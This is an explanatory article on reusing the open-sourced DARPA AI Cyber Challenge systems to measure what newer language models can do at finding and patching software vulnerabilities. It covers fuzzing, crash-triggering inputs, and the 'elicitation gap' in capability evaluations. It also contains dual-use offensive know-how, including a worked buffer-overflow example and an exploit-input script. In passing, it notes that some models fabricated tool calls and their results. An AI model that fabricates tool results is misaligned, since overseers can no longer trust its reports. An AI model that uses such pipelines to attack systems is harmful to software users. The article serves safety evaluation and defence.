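# Reusing the open-sourced AI Cyber Challenge systems to test what newer AI models can do

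## What are the AI Cyber Challenge systems, and what is an elicitation harness?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition for software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. The entries are called cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), a term from DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016). *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the technical report of the winning team, Team Atlanta, explains that the earlier systems worked on simplified compiled programs in a controlled testbed, while AIxCC used real open-source projects in C and Java and gave the teams large language models to build with.

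The finalists had to open-source their systems, so anyone can download one and try to replace its 2025 language models with newer ones. A safety evaluator might do this to learn how much damage a new model could do, and an attacker might do it to find flaws worth exploiting. Whether this works depends on what these systems do and how much the tools around a model change what it achieves.

### From source code to patch

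According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a system received the source code of a real project for each challenge, along with a deadline and tools to build the code and run inputs through it. The system had to find a vulnerability, prove it with an input that triggers it, and write a patch that fixes it without breaking the program. The system was not given the number or types of vulnerabilities.

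To illustrate the steps, suppose a C library reads images in an invented format called TIMG. Each file starts with those four letters, followed by one byte that gives the length of a comment, and then the comment.

```c
int read_comment(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char comment[64];
    if (size < 5 || memcmp(data, "TIMG", 4) != 0) return -1;
    uint8_t n = data[4];            // comment length, taken from the file
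    memcpy(comment, data + 5, n);   // copies n bytes into 64 bytes of space
    return show_comment(comment, n);
}
```

The programmer set aside 64 bytes for the comment and forgot to check `n`, which can be as high as 255. A file with a 200-byte comment makes the function write 136 bytes past the end of that space, overwriting whatever the program keeps there. An attacker who picks those bytes carefully can sometimes take control of the program.

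The standard automatic way to find such a fault is fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs to make it crash. A library does not run on its own, so the fuzzer needs a fuzz target, a small function that takes an array of bytes and passes them to the code under test. For TIMG, the fuzz target would be a single call to `read_comment`. According to LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for the fuzzer that DARPA used to check submissions, the fuzzer starts from a collection of sample files, alters them at random, and records which parts of the code each altered file reaches. When a file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further.

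Without this record, the fuzzer would rarely get past even TIMG's four opening letters, which random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion tries. With it, if the code compares the letters one at a time, the fuzzer can keep the first file that begins with T, then the first that begins with TI, and so on. Each letter takes a few hundred guesses when the changes fall in the right place. Having a valid image among the samples makes the search easier still, because the letters are already correct and 191 of the 256 possible values of the length byte overrun the buffer. Other formats are much harder. PNG images, which LLVM uses as an example, carry a checksum in every chunk, so a randomly altered file usually fails that check before it reaches the code worth testing. Someone who reads the source code can construct the right file without searching, which is one reason to include a language model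 in such a system.

A fault does not always crash the program. Writing one byte past the end of a buffer, for example, often has no visible effect. Fuzzing therefore relies on sanitizers, which are checks the compiler adds to the program to report memory errors and other faults as they happen. The best known, AddressSanitizer, would stop the TIMG library at the faulty copy and print its location, and the fuzzer would save the file that caused the fault. That file is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that reproducibly triggers a fault through a fuzz target. DARPA rejected PoVs that did not reproduce reliably and gave no points for those that only exposed a mistake in the fuzz target. Unlike in the semifinal, it accepted crashes that no sanitizer had reported.

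The next step is to write a patch. The obvious one rejects any file in which `n` exceeds 64, but that fixes only part of the bug. A six-byte file with a length byte of 60 passes the new check, and the copy then reads 59 bytes beyond the end of the file's own data. DARPA applied each patch, rebuilt the project, ran its functional tests, and scored the patch against the vulnerabilities that all the teams and the organisers had found. A partial fix that passed the checks of the system that wrote it could still fail on another team's input.

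Each challenge was either a full scan or a delta scan. In a full scan, the system searched the whole codebase. In a delta scan, it also received a code change, and only faults that the change introduced or exposed counted. If a change to the TIMG library deleted the check on `n`, that deletion is the delta. The fault can also be outside the changed lines. DARPA gives the example of a new configuration setting that switches on old, faulty code.

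The organisers drew the projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software at no charge to its developers. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects by May 2025. Every project in it comes with fuzz targets and instructions for building the code with sanitizers. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic study of the competition co-written by members of Team Atlanta, report that the semifinal had instead required separate engineering for each repository. A system that can process one OSS-Fuzz project can in principle process the others, so the common format is also useful outside the contest.

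### The final

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA revoked the teams' access to their own systems at the start. The systems could reach only the competition's servers, approved commercial language models and whatever they needed to build the projects. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits, and submissions made after either budget ran out did not score.

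Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' complete database, count 53 challenge projects. Five lacked fuzz targets and did not count towards the score. The other 48 came from 24 repositories and contained 63 challenge vulnerabilities, which are known flaws that the organisers placed or kept in the code so that they could score their discovery. Forty of these vulnerabilities were in C and 23 in Java. Older documents give different totals. Kim and colleagues list 55 challenges, and DARPA first announced 70 vulnerabilities, then corrected the number in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

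Of the scored challenges, 32 were delta scans, limited to six hours each, and 16 were full scans, limited to twelve. The repositories ranged from 16,000 lines of code (libexif, which reads photo metadata) to 4.9 million (Wireshark, which analyses network traffic). Eight challenges had no planted vulnerability, so a system could score on them only by finding previously unknown flaws.

AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai* documents one of the full scans. The project was systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, and the organisers added four vulnerabilities to it that any fuzzer would hit quickly. At least eight of the project's roughly 50 fuzz targets could trigger one of the four, so a system would collect many crashes. The difficulty was working out which crashes shared a cause, which a system had to do before it could write the right patches.

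Most of the challenge vulnerabilities were new ones that the organisers wrote by hand, modelled on historical bugs, to keep models from recalling a published bug from training. *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway*, posted by the finalist Trail of Bits on 2 July 2025, instead describes actual historic vulnerabilities that the organisers often re-injected. Anyone who reuses the challenges to test a later model would want to know which description fits each vulnerability, because a re-injected bug is much easier for a model to recall.

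Systems scored points for more than finding vulnerabilities. A PoV earned one to two points and a patch three to six. A system could also earn up to one point for judging whether a static-analysis report (a tool's warning about suspicious code, with no triggering input) described a real flaw, and up to seven for correctly linking findings that belonged to the same vulnerability. A wrong link could lose as many points. Late submissions were worth half, and inaccurate ones reduced the whole score for the challenge. A contest total is therefore a poor measure of what a model can find, and a count of vulnerabilities found or patched is easier to interpret.

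### Elicitation, and two meanings of "harness"

A language model only turns text into text, so to do any of the work above it needs a program around it that supplies the source code, compiles the result, runs the fuzz target and returns the output. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, regards the quality of that program as part of the measurement. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: careful prompts, access to tools such as a command line, making several attempts and choosing among them, and a scaffold, which is code that takes the model through a task step by step. Evaluators who leave these out may significantly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could achieve.

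Practitioners now tend to call everything around the model a harness. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) lists the usual contents as prompts, tools, sandboxes, memory and checkers. Security researchers were already using the word for a fuzz target, the code that feeds input to the software under test. DARPA's guide calls this code a "challenge harness", and the competition's other documents follow the same usage. A report of a weak harness could therefore mean that the TIMG fuzz target reaches too little of the library, or that the model had no debugger. It is safer to call the code that feeds the software a *fuzz target* and the tools, prompts and control code around the model an *elicitation harness*. A complete cyber reasoning system is an elicitation harness for the model inside it, and it runs fuzz targets as part of its work.

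The choice of elicitation harness can greatly affect a model's score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. Part of that difference is probably because the best scaffolds often build in prior knowledge of the benchmark. In a more controlled comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on a test of general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in the best scaffold than in the worst when runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and 14 points higher when they were counted as failures. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less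 on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

### The elicitation gap

Let S(h, m) be the score of model m in elicitation harness h, with the tasks and the scoring fixed. Suppose an assessment used the elicitation harness h₀, and let H be the set of all those available. The elicitation gap is then

gap(h₀, m) = max over h in H of S(h, m) − S(h₀, m).

The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's score in the best available elicitation harness and its score in the one the assessment used. The gap is zero if the assessment used the best harness. Starace's gap is instead the best score minus the worst, which is the largest the elicitation gap could be among his three scaffolds.

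Suppose there are 100 vulnerabilities to find, two models and three elicitation harnesses (all numbers in this example are invented). One harness is a plain coding agent, meaning a general-purpose agent such as Claude Code or Codex with short instructions and no specialised security pipeline.

| Elicitation harness | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple command-line loop | 12 | 30 |
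| Plain coding agent | 25 | 55 |
| Engineered security system | 40 | 50 |

An assessment that used the simple loop would report a score of 30 for the newer model, which is 25 below the best available score of 55. For the older model, the gap is 40 − 12 = 28. If a developer's safety policy called for stronger safeguards at a score of 50, the assessment would place the newer model well below that threshold, although anybody with a coding agent could get it to score above 50. The table also shows that changing the model and the elicitation harness together can mislead. The older model scores 40 in the engineered system and the newer one scores 30 in the simple loop, which would wrongly suggest that the newer model is less capable. Comparing scores within a row shows what the newer model adds, and comparing them within a column shows what an elicitation harness adds.

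The running budget is also part of h. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a score under a tight limit may reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

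Scores vary from run to run, so the maximum over H is partly luck. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tells evaluators to use the best available scaffolding and the version that scores highest, but to tune on a separate set of development tasks before running the real test. It described this advice as reasoned guesswork that it had not yet tried out in full. The maximum also cannot include a better elicitation harness that nobody has built yet, so a newly published harness can widen the gap of an existing assessment but cannot narrow it.

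### Why the released systems look suitable

Building a good elicitation harness takes a lot of time and money, and most evaluators cannot spend long on it. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI agents can complete, and put less effort into the rest. The AIxCC finalists were specialist teams in a two-year competition, and each had $100,000 of cloud computing and $150,000 of model credits for development alone. Their systems already build a project, run the fuzzers, pass code and crash reports to a model, and check the patches it returns. They can run for days without human intervention, and they work with a project format used by over 1,000 open-source projects.

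AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* offers the competition's challenges and scoring pipeline alongside the seven systems, so an evaluator could in principle download an elicitation harness, a test and a marking scheme together. Attackers can download the same systems, so the systems belong in H for any assessment concerned with misuse, even if the evaluator would prefer a different elicitation harness.

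## What did DARPA make the finalists release, and what can be downloaded today?

Under DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), to accept one of the seven $2 million semifinal prizes and compete in the final, a team had to agree to release its system under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that reviews such licences. Each team had to release both its semifinal and final systems within two weeks of the end of the final in August 2025. Before competing, every finalist had to give DARPA all the files needed to build and run its system, so DARPA could publish the system if the team failed to.

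No team eliminated in the semifinal had to release anything, not even the small businesses that DARPA had given $1 million each at the start. The requirement therefore applied to seven of the nearly 40 teams whose systems DARPA tested in that round.

When it announced the finalists, DARPA (2024) said the open-source requirement should get the technology to security specialists and software developers sooner. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for software research, said in the agency's podcast, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), that the teams had to open-source their work "to get their money". Both meant the release to help defenders fix their own software, so the systems may not be convenient for measuring language models.

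### What the condition covered

Each team had to release all the source code and other files it produced for its entry, including any models it had trained. DARPA exempted intellectual property that existed before the competition began in March 2024, as well as external commercial products. The second exemption matters more here because the finalists relied mainly on commercial language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In the notation S(h, m), the teams released h, and the user has to supply m.

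DARPA added rules for custom models in the scoring guide for the final. A team that used one had to publish the model's architecture, weights and configuration under a licence that lets others use and reproduce it. The training data could stay private as long as the organisers had access to it. These rules affected very little in practice, since Zhang and colleagues found that two teams fine-tuned open models and only one, Team Atlanta, deployed the result. It used a version of Meta's Llama to gather relevant code for its patching agents.

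A downloaded system may not include everything the original had. Zhang and colleagues mention that some teams gave their fuzzers private collections of sample files. These files make a fuzzer's search easier, so if a team's repository lacks them, the released system could find fewer vulnerabilities than it did in the contest, even with the same model.

### The seven systems

The first four systems were released on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the results at the DEF CON security conference. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme manager, Carney, gave 10 August as the date for the fifth and 24 August for the last two. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reported five releases when it was written, and by 22 September DARPA reported that all seven were out.

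Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven codebases to find out why hardly anyone outside the original teams was using them. The last column of the table comes from their paper, *OSS-CRS*.

| System | Team | Place in final | Release date (announced 8 August 2025) | Help for running it on one machine, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 1 | 8 August | None |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 2 | 8 August | Standalone version |
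| RoboDuck | Theori | 3 | 8 August | Standalone version |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 4 | 10 August | Standalone version |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 5 | 8 August | Local deployment guide |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 24 August | None |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 7 | 24 August | None |

Evaluators should name the version of a system they ran, because every team has more than one. AIxCC's archive links to a semifinal release and a final release for each team, and some teams also published the standalone version listed above. Buttercup, for example, has at least three versions. According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!*, the company tuned the standalone one to fit the AI budget of an individual project. It is a different elicitation harness from the version that took second place, and a score from one is weak evidence of how the other would perform.

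### Licences and what they permit

DARPA states that all seven systems carry OSI-approved licences, but each team chose its own, and the archive does not list the choices. Anyone planning to reuse a system should therefore read the licence file, which DARPA required each team to put at the top level of its repository. DARPA offered the short, permissive MIT licence as an example. AlternativeTo's *Buttercup (CRS)*, an entry in a software directory, lists Buttercup under AGPL-3.0, which imposes more obligations than MIT. For RoboDuck, SourcePulse's *aixcc-afc-archive*, a third-party summary of Theori's repository, reports that the README names no licence, but the terms belong in the separate licence file.

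The OSI only approves licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute the software for any purpose, so no team could have met DARPA's condition with a licence for defenders only. The MIT licence, for example, grants permission "without restriction" and requires only that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. An attacker therefore has the same permission as a hospital or a safety institute. Breaking into a computer with the software is still a crime, but the licence doesn't let the team control who downloads it.

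An evaluator can therefore replace the model, rewrite the prompts, raise the spending limit and publish the score without asking the team that built the system. The AGPL's main extra duty is to share source code, but an institute that runs a modified Buttercup on its own machines can keep its changes private. If it gives the modified version to an AI developer to repeat the test, it must supply the source code under the same licence. It must also offer the source to outsiders who use the modified version over a network. This could be a nuisance if the institute wants to keep its best prompts secret, since prompts are often part of the code.

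The permission does not extend to the commercial models. Their developers set separate terms and can refuse or end a customer's access.

The licences also offer no warranty, and the MIT licence provides the software "as is". This matters in practice as well as legally. Zhang and colleagues attribute some teams' poor results in the final to unstable systems rather than a lack of capability, even though the teams had just finished preparing those systems themselves. An evaluator who gets a low score from a downloaded copy has to find out whether the model or the software around it failed.

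### The archive and the missing benchmark data

AIxCC's archive holds the challenges, the scoring pipeline and the competition API, which the organisers used in the final round to send challenges to the systems and receive their submissions. The pipeline calculates scores from a round's logs, so anyone testing a new model would have to produce logs in the same format, most likely by running the competition API. An interactive visualiser lets people browse the challenge code and see how vulnerabilities are detected.

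The archive also contains SHERPA, a tool that writes fuzz targets for code an attacker can reach. It is not one of the finalists' systems, which did not have to write fuzz targets to score points because DARPA supplied them for every scored challenge. SHERPA could therefore be useful to someone testing software outside OSS-Fuzz.

The archive is missing one promised item, the Cyber Reasoning Unified Model Benchmark System (CRUMBS), whose name suggests it is meant for evaluating models. Under Carney's timetable, the competition's data and telemetry were due in October 2025, after the organisers had reported the flaws involved to the software's maintainers. In March 2026, AIxCC's *Data Explorer* still described the CRUMBS data as "coming soon" and gave unfinished disclosures as the reason. At the end of August 2026, the archive's front page invited visitors to use CRUMBS but had no entry for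 it. Zhang and colleagues also described the competition data as awaiting DARPA's official release.

The disclosures concern previously unknown vulnerabilities that the systems found during the final in the real projects on which the challenges were based. DARPA announced 18 of them in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across 10 projects, including 12 that the systems had patched. The data include inputs that trigger these flaws, so publishing the data early would help attackers. The organisers keep the details private until the maintainers release a fix or a standard 90-day period runs out. For a flaw reported in August 2025, that period ended in November. The embargo alone therefore hardly explains a delay of about a year, unless the organisers sent some of the reports much later.

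DARPA required the systems to log how they used their language models, including the inputs and outputs, but the delay leaves evaluators without those logs as a baseline. With them, someone who put a 2026 model into Buttercup could compare it with the 2025 run challenge by challenge. For now, evaluators have to rely on the published results or pay to run the old models again, where the developers still offer them. Even the full logs might not explain much about why a system behaved as it did. Zhang and colleagues found that the telemetry, which the organisers had designed for live monitoring and scoring, was poorly suited to that purpose.

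A partial substitute, the *CRSBench Dataset*, is already available. It contains 134 challenge projects in C, C++ and Java, each with source code, build scripts and a record of the known vulnerabilities. Chin said in a May 2026 talk, *OSS-CRS*, that the projects come from AIxCC challenges and Team Atlanta's internal benchmarks. To download the dataset, a user has to log in, share contact details and accept its conditions. It provides test problems with answers but does not replace the record of what the finalists' systems did. An evaluator must also keep the answers out of the tested model's reach, which is easy during a test but much harder to guarantee for a later model's training data.

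### Upkeep

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, but not to keep them working afterwards. After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million, in steps of $10,000 and up to $200,000 per team, for getting the technology into software that critical infrastructure depends on. A team could earn that money without changing its public repository.

By May 2026, the released systems were "largely unmaintained", according to Chin. The owners of two repositories had archived them, making them read-only. Three more showed no activity, and two were active. The text of Chin's slide doesn't name the systems, but the active two are probably Buttercup and FuzzingBrain. Trail of Bits committed to using its prize winnings to maintain Buttercup, according to *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). FuzzingBrain has moved to OpenSSF,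 which also hosts OSS-CRS, the framework that Chin and colleagues built for running such systems on ordinary machines.

"Active" can also describe a system other than the one that competed. Trail of Bits maintains the standalone Buttercup but no longer maintains either competition version. Theori keeps its repository only as an archive and, according to SourcePulse, does not plan to update it.

Neglect matters more for these systems than for a self-contained program, because they depend on services that other companies run and change. Code in an archived repository can stop working even if nobody has edited it since August 2025. Chin and colleagues point out that each team built its own software for calling models and tracking their cost, and that each would have to update it separately as the model providers and cloud platforms change.

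For the final, DARPA required that a single command set up a working system in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with written instructions for anything else the organisers needed. The competition versions depend on servers that the organisers have since shut down. Users must also bring their own access to a model and pay for it, and with careless choices RoboDuck can cost more than $1,000 an hour in model charges. DARPA did not ask for stable interfaces between the parts of a system, and Chin and colleagues found none that would let a researcher connect, for example, one team's fuzzer to another team's patcher.

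An evaluator who wants to use one of the less active systems will probably have to repair and maintain their own copy, which the licence allows. If two institutes do this separately, they will have different elicitation harnesses under the same name, and their scores will be comparable only if they share their changes.

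## What does the language model do inside a released system?

The model reads code, writes inputs and writes patches. Ordinary software builds the project, runs the fuzzers, checks whether an input crashes the program, and submits the results. Putting a new model into one of these systems therefore changes only the steps that call a model. All seven systems depend on a model for patching, but they vary widely in how much they use one to find vulnerabilities.

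### Two routes to a proof of vulnerability

One route is fuzzing with help from a model. In every system except FuzzingBrain, a model writes some of the fuzzer's sample files, called seeds. The model reads the fuzz target, works out what input the code expects and, in most systems, writes a short Python script that generates the file. For the TIMG library, the script would output the four opening letters, a length byte and a short comment. A script can also compress data or calculate a checksum, which is hard for a model to do when it writes out a file byte by byte.

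Seeds also help when the fuzzer stops reaching new code. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell prompt the model for an input that reaches code the fuzzer has missed. Theori (2025) found that RoboDuck's agent could often reach new code even when fuzzing with the existing seeds had stopped making progress.

The other route is direct generation, in which the model looks for the bug itself and writes an input to trigger it. In a delta scan, the system can show the model the code change. A full scan may involve thousands of functions, so the system first has to choose candidates. FuzzingBrain uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to list the functions that a fuzz target can reach, then has models rank them by how likely they are to be vulnerable. RoboDuck collects reports from Infer, a conventional static-analysis tool, and from models that read the code one function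 or several files at a time. Most of these reports are wrong. Theori put Infer's false-positive rate at around 99.9% in its setup, so RoboDuck has to filter the reports before spending money on trying to trigger the bugs they describe.

Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, describe how FuzzingBrain then writes an input. In a delta scan, its simplest strategy gives the model the code change, the source of the fuzz target and some advice about the kinds of fault the sanitizer can detect. The model replies with a Python script that creates a file called `x.bin`. For TIMG, the script could be a single line:

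```python
open("x.bin", "wb").write(b"TIMG" + bytes([200]) + b"A" * 200)
```

FuzzingBrain runs the script and passes the file to the fuzz target. If the sanitizer reports an error, the system has a PoV. Otherwise, it sends the model the program's output and a summary of which lines of code the input reached, and asks for another attempt. By default, the system tries five models in order, giving each five attempts, and stops the whole strategy after 30 minutes.

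The two routes also help each other. A model's failed input is often nearly right, so FuzzingBrain saves it in a folder shared with the fuzzer and deletes it after ten minutes to keep the folder small. If the model had written a TIMG file with a length byte of 50, nothing would crash, but the fuzzer would only need to change that one byte. Theori sometimes saw the fuzzer use an agent's failed attempts to crash a program before the agent did. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also guide the model using the code that the fuzzers have reached, and an input that reaches the faulty code without triggering the fault gives an agent a good place to start.

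This exchange makes it hard to say how much of a result is due to the model. Zhang and colleagues usually could not tell which technique had found a given vulnerability in the final. Two findings give indirect evidence of the models' contribution. Sheng and colleagues report that in the unscored practice rounds, FuzzingBrain's models found nearly all of its PoVs and its fuzzer found only one or two, but the team had put little effort into fuzzing. In the final, the seven systems together found 22 vulnerabilities that an ordinary fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models.

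### The patch loop

All seven systems patch bugs roughly the same way. A model proposes a change, ordinary software rebuilds the project and tests it, and any failure goes back to the model for another try. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell first run a separate root-cause analysis, because the line that crashes may be far from the mistake. For example, the TIMG library crashes at the copy, but the mistake is the missing check on the length byte.

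The systems have the model write the change in different forms. FuzzingBrain has it rewrite the whole function and then computes the difference. Buttercup has it write replacement snippets. RoboDuck has it write a diff, the standard format for code changes. Models often got the diff's line numbers wrong, so RoboDuck uses approximate matching to find where each change belongs. In one of Theori's logs, the match failed repeatedly because the file contained similar code in several places, and the model eventually succeeded by splitting the patch into four.

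Before submitting a patch, a system checks that the project still builds and that the PoV no longer works. Every system except BugBuster also runs the project's own tests. These checks can miss a partial fix, like the TIMG patch that only rejects lengths above 64. To catch such fixes, Buttercup tests each patch against up to 15 PoVs per sanitizer. Artiphishell fuzzes the patched program for another five minutes, which would probably be enough to find the short file that still breaks TIMG.

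RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse can also submit patches for suspected vulnerabilities they have not triggered. This can fix a bug that is easy to see and hard to reach, but the system has no crash to test the patch against. FuzzingBrain tries this only after half the time has passed, then briefly fuzzes the patched program to look for new crashes.

### One bug in RoboDuck

For one practice round, the organisers hid a backdoor in FreeRDP, a program of about 500,000 lines for controlling a computer remotely. They disguised it with meaningless comments and confusing names. When a message contains a certain tag, the program copies data from the network into memory and runs it. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) traces how RoboDuck handled the backdoor.

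A model reading the source code flagged the function as a backdoor and explained why in two sentences. RoboDuck then asked a model whether the report was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. It ranks reports by a score between 0 and 1, based on the probabilities the model assigns to those two words rather than on the word it chooses. The backdoor got the maximum score, at a cost of $0.004. A project can produce tens of thousands of reports, and the next step costs about $0.50 for each, so RoboDuck sends on at most the top 20%.

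Next, an agent running OpenAI's o4-mini traced the path from the fuzz target to the backdoor. It listed what an input would need, including two message headers, the tag, a length and some data. This cost about $0.80. RoboDuck then started three agents in parallel to write the input, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Each could call on other agents to answer questions about the code, run a debugger or write a function that encodes the input. One had some trouble encoding the tag but then crashed the program, and RoboDuck stopped the other two. FreeRDP printed about 60 kilobytes of output as it crashed, too much to show the model, so the agent only received an error message. The ordinary code around the agent detected the crash and saved the input.

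RoboDuck starts work on a patch and a PoV at the same time, because DARPA awarded more points for early submissions. Theori illustrates this with a different bug, a buffer overflow in the database SQLite. RoboDuck wrote the first patch before it had a PoV. The PoV later showed that the patch was incomplete, so RoboDuck tried again, using the PoV as a test.

The backdoor was fairly easy for the models to recognise. An integer overflow in the same program was much harder to trigger, and Theori's fuzzers had never found it in many hours of running. Infer's report gave little more than the function, the line and the type of fault. The agent's early inputs failed, and the debugging agent pointed out that they lacked an identifier the protocol requires. The PoV took 40 minutes and $4.25 in model charges. Theori picked these logs as interesting examples, and RoboDuck rarely triggered this overflow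 in other runs. The full set of attempts on a project, including many on false reports, cost hundreds of dollars, so the price of one success is a poor guide to the cost of a search.

### From fuzzing-centred to model-led designs

The table orders the systems roughly by how much they rely on a model to find vulnerabilities, starting with the most fuzzing-centred. The order of the middle three is approximate.

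| System | How it finds triggering inputs | How it writes patches |
|---|---|---|
| BugBuster | Fuzzing and program analysis, with model-written seeds | One agent in 16 configurations |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with model-written seeds | One workflow that starts with cheap models and moves to expensive ones |
| Buttercup | Fuzzing with model-written seeds, plus a model task that looks for bugs | Several specialised agents in a fixed order |
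| Artiphishell | Many fuzzing techniques, plus agents that write PoVs | One full agent and one simpler patcher that calls the model once |
| Atlantis | Several fuzzers, symbolic execution and model-written input generators, plus agents that write PoVs | Eight different agents, stopping at the first valid patch |
| RoboDuck | Agents that go from bug report to PoV, with fuzzing as a backup | An agent that can ask another one about the code |
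| FuzzingBrain | Ten model-led strategies, alongside one basic fuzzer | Thirteen model-led strategies |

Atlantis uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would make the program follow a chosen path. Lacrosse also asks models to identify candidate bugs, but uses the answers only for patching.

Other accounts classify some systems differently. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, written from interviews before the code was public, classed BugBuster and Atlantis as balanced hybrids. Zhang and colleagues, who later read the code, found that BugBuster relied mainly on fuzzing and program analysis to find bugs. Theori believed that no other team used models to write PoVs directly, but Zhang and colleagues found that Atlantis, Buttercup, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell also did.

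A system's place on this line does not predict how much it spends on models. Buttercup spent far more than either model-led system. Kim and colleagues report that Buttercup sent its models 12.8 billion input tokens, about three times as many as Atlantis and 30 times as many as FuzzingBrain.

### Choices made for the models of 2025

Trail of Bits designed Buttercup to give models only small, well-defined problems. According to the project's web page, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup*, the system used no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It used mid-priced models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and the conference slides *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (Trail of Bits, 2025) list GPT-4.1 as the preferred model for patching. Michael Brown, who led the design, told OpenSSF's podcast in 2026 that models were poor at finding a crashing input just by reading code, so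 Buttercup left most of that work to fuzzers. He also said that newer reasoning models break large problems down themselves. A newer model might therefore gain less from Buttercup's fixed sequence of agents, or even do better without it.

Theori chose a model-led design for RoboDuck partly because it expected the system to improve "for free" as models did. But many of RoboDuck's details compensate for weaknesses of particular models. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains that smaller models sometimes made up both a tool call and its result, so about a third of the agents require the model to make a real tool call at every step. Some models, including o4-mini, kept going after they had enough information, so RoboDuck tells them to finish once the conversation reaches a certain length. Most agents also have narrow tools for looking up code instead of a command line, because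 a careless search can fill the model's context window with irrelevant text. The filter that ranks bug reports works only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities of individual tokens.

A fine-tuned model gathers code for Atlantis's patching agents. Team Atlanta ran it on its own cloud machines, so replacing the commercial models leaves it in place. An evaluator would have to remove it to measure a new model alone, or else report the result as a score for both models.

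### What decided the final

The category scores below, from Zhang and colleagues, already include the penalty for inaccurate submissions. The percentages show the share of its model credits that each team used.

| System | PoVs | Patches | Judging static-analysis reports | Linking findings | Final score | Model spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $29,400 (59%) |
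| Buttercup | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $21,100 (42%) |
| RoboDuck | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $11,500 (23%) |
| FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | $12,200 (24%) |
| Artiphishell | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | $2,900 (6%) |
| BugBuster | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | $1,100 (2%) |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | $600 (1%) |

Zhang and colleagues, who include organisers and members of several finalist teams, concluded that stability and accuracy decided the order, so the results don't show which design was best or that spending more on models wins. Atlantis was ahead by the end of the second of the final's seven phases, but it gained most of its lead later, after its closest rivals had stopped working. Buttercup showed no activity after the third phase and RoboDuck none after the fourth. FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth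 day, and its team never found out why, because the logs were on temporary machines that disappeared after the contest. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability, then ran out of resources and crashed.

BugBuster found 41 vulnerabilities by the official count, two fewer than Atlantis, with about $1,100 of model use. It came sixth because a bug in its submission software lost it most of its patch points. The choice of challenges also helped its PoV score. The organisers had made many of the C vulnerabilities easy to fuzz, as in the systemd challenge, and they released most of these in the later phases, when several other systems were down.

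The Java results are a fairer comparison of the designs, because the organisers released all but one of the Java vulnerabilities in the first two phases. The two model-led systems, RoboDuck (31.6) and FuzzingBrain (29.7), had the highest PoV scores for Java, followed by Atlantis (27.0) and BugBuster (21.1). This suggests that relying on models did help with Java, although there were only 23 vulnerabilities and Atlantis failed to run on any challenge from Apache POI, a library for Office documents.

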